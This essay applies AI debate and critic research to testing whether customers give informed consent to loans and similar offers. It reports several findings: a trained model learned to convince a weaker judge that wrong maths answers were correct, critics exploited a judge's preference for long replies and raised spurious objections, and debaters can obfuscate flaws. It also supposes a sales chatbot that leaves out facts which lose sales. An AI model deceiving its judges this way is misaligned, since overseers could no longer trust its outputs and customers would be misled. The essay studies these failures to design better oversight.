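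Irving and colleagues first tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier received only a few pixels of each image. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later experiments used written arguments and had mixed results. Several compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

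Debate helped most clearly when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the 2024 experiments, it helped less when judges could see everything, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This is fairly encouraging for consent, because a customer who has never seen the company's price list resembles the judge who can't read the text. The results suggest that challengers would help more by revealing hidden facts than by arguing about facts the customer already has.

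*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read an exchange between AI models and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change reliably after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

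A debate corrected some false beliefs that a single adviser left in place. But guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether a lender has told the truth. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting is a reasonable way to decide whether the software reads pharmacy payments, but not whether a particular applicant should mind that it does.

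AI judges were less dependable. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, though that fall could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues had similar AI judges deliberate in groups, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. This is a reason to avoid using several copies of the same AI model as checkers.

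*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a format closer to the test of consent. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, and made no difference in the other two.

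The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims. In those pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many of the right ones as before. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarise the critic's objections and treat them as evidence. This supports having a separate checker, as does earlier research, cited by Elasky and colleagues, in which AI critics sometimes invented problems.

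A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A test of consent could therefore use fewer rounds, but it should keep the company's reply. A judge that has both the problem and the solution can often see that an objection is weak without a rebuttal, but a customer who hears about two charges can't work out that there is also a £50 credit.

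Using debate in training can also change how a model behaves afterwards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solved mathematics problems and earned rewards when a weaker model judged its answers correct. Without a critic, it learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model acted as a critic, earning rewards for convincing the judge that the solutions were wrong, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

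A lender that rewards its chatbot for acceptances has much the same problem as the model without a critic. Adding a challenger during training might stop the chatbot from learning to leave out facts that lose sales, but a result from mathematics may not carry over to loans.

All these experiments depend on knowing the right answer. Kenton and colleagues needed the answers to show that debate had worked, though they didn't use them to train the debaters. Researchers have no such answer for whether the applicant should trade her privacy for a loan. They can score whether a challenger's facts are true and whether people change their minds, but people who change their minds don't necessarily make better decisions.

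A partial test could give people choices with a known best answer. For example, participants could receive the tariff's actual total in cash, so anyone who wants more money should refuse the tariff with the £20 credit. This would show whether challengers help people pursue a simple goal, but not whether they help people weigh money against privacy.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can succeed by making a flaw too hard for the other debater to locate, without hiding it completely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this "obfuscated arguments problem" using prime numbers.

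Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But finding the factors could take longer than anyone has. When he picks a range to dispute, Alice divides it into smaller ranges and repeats the claim. If Bob has to point to the false claim, he will probably lose even though he is right.

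A lender could do something similar without meaning to. Its software may use hundreds of pieces of information about each applicant, and the lender may claim that no single one reveals illness. The challenger might be able to show that ill applicants pay more than otherwise similar healthy ones, but not which information is responsible. If the challenger had to name the exact omitted fact, the lender would win.

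Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one claim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and she gains more the further off his estimate was. The debate continues with smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one.

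Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim into ten and the same thing happens, his next error is about one point. Alice therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can match Alice on average with comparable computing effort. Their proof requires that she make only a few claims in each round, because his effort grows exponentially with the number of claims.

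This protection also lets Bob defeat some good arguments by doubting many of their steps a little. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer the smaller questions herself and her argument is stable. Stability is measured by a number, ρ, which limits how much small errors can add up. If each small claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an earlier definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

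An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has ρ = 10. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion could have a 50% chance of being false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this fragile argument with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. That claim has ρ = 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

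The lender's claim that none of its data reveals illness is fragile. The lender would do better to show that the software offers the same rate to pairs of applicants who differ only in their pharmacy payments. Requiring this kind of argument seems fair, because the lender built the software and can run the comparison. However, prover-estimator debate is still a theoretical proposal, and it could settle only what the software does, not whether the applicant would object.

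### How good was the search?

If a challenger finds nothing, the offer may have no hidden drawbacks, or the challenger may not have looked hard. An auditor can test this by taking offers whose screens are complete and deleting some facts from the screens but leaving them in the records for the challenger to find. The auditor should use the altered offers only in the test, so that no real customer sees a misleading screen.

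Suppose the auditor plants 20 omissions and the challenger finds 16, or 80%. If the challenger also finds 12 real omissions, and real ones are as easy to find as planted ones, there are probably about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real omissions in total. With only 20 planted omissions, the 95% interval for the challenger's success rate is wide, from about 58% to 92%, which would put the total between 13 and 21.

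The planted omissions need to resemble the real ones. If an auditor only deletes fees from price lists, the test will show only how well the challenger reads price lists. Some omissions should matter only in combination, like the exit fee and the price rise, and some should be in places that are hard to search, such as the software's code. The auditor should also include offers with nothing missing, to see whether the challenger raises false alarms.

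Another method needs no planted facts but at least two challengers, who search separately and then compare lists. Suppose one finds 12 omitted facts, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 facts. To estimate how many exist, notice that the second challenger found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of all the facts, then her 10 facts are two-thirds of 15:

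N ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

This suggests that they have missed one. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 study of fish migration and apply it to researchers' searches for relevant papers. In one of their examples, two people found 177 and 265 papers, with 171 in common, for a total of 271. Webster and Kemp estimate that the searchers missed about four.

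The simple formula is unreliable for small numbers. For searches in which both people look for everything, Webster and Kemp recommend a different estimate of the number missed:

(12 − 8 + 1) × (10 − 8 + 1) / 8 = 15 / 8 ≈ 1.9

The two challengers have probably missed about two facts, not one. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so they could easily have missed none or four.

Both formulas assume that every fact is equally easy to find and that one challenger's success doesn't affect the other's. Suppose 25 facts were omitted, 15 in the contract and 10 in code that neither challenger opens. The challengers could still find 12 and 10 facts with 8 in common. The simple formula would then give 15, and nothing in those counts would show that it had missed the 10 facts in the code.

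The same error occurs in a milder form whenever some facts are harder to find than others. Both challengers tend to find the easy facts, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The formula divides by the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, two copies of the same AI model might produce identical lists of 12 facts. The estimate would be (12 × 12) / 12 = 12, which would imply that they had missed nothing. If the challengers instead divide up the records, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

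Software engineers face this problem when they estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. With only two challengers, it is safer to treat the estimate of 15 as a minimum. It would help to use more challengers with different skills, such as a lawyer, a programmer and someone who has been turned down for a loan. Planting a few omissions in the code would show whether any of the challengers look there.

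Even an accurate count of missing facts doesn't show how much they matter. One missing fact about an exit fee may matter more than the 14 the challengers found.

### Frightening people out of good choices

A challenger that is rewarded for refusals has the same kind of incentive as a lender that earns money from acceptances. The challenger can select true facts that favor refusal, describe them in alarming words and keep talking.

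Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this in early experiments that didn't limit the length of the critic's replies. The replies grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

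A checker can reject a false objection, but not a true one that only frightens people. For example, a borrower might hear that some people who took out this loan lost their homes, without hearing that it happened to one in 50,000. Challengers should have to say how often any risk they mention occurs, and also give the main risks of refusing. Length limits should apply to both sides, and the company should always have a chance to reply.

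As with approval screens for AI agents, testers must also count the good offers that people refuse. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 100 of them would refuse if they were fully informed. A challenger that persuades 80 of these 100 to refuse, but also puts off 10% of the other 900, has stopped 90 people from getting loans they would have wanted. A bad loan may do far more harm than a missed good one, but a patient frightened out of a life-saving operation may die.

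Putting a challenger in front of every customer would make these mistakes more common and take up the time of people who don't want to debate their electricity bill. In most cases it would be better for challengers to argue before a panel. The company could then add to the ordinary screen the few facts that made a lasting difference. For an irreversible decision such as donating a kidney, a donor who wants to hear from a challenger might speak to one directly.
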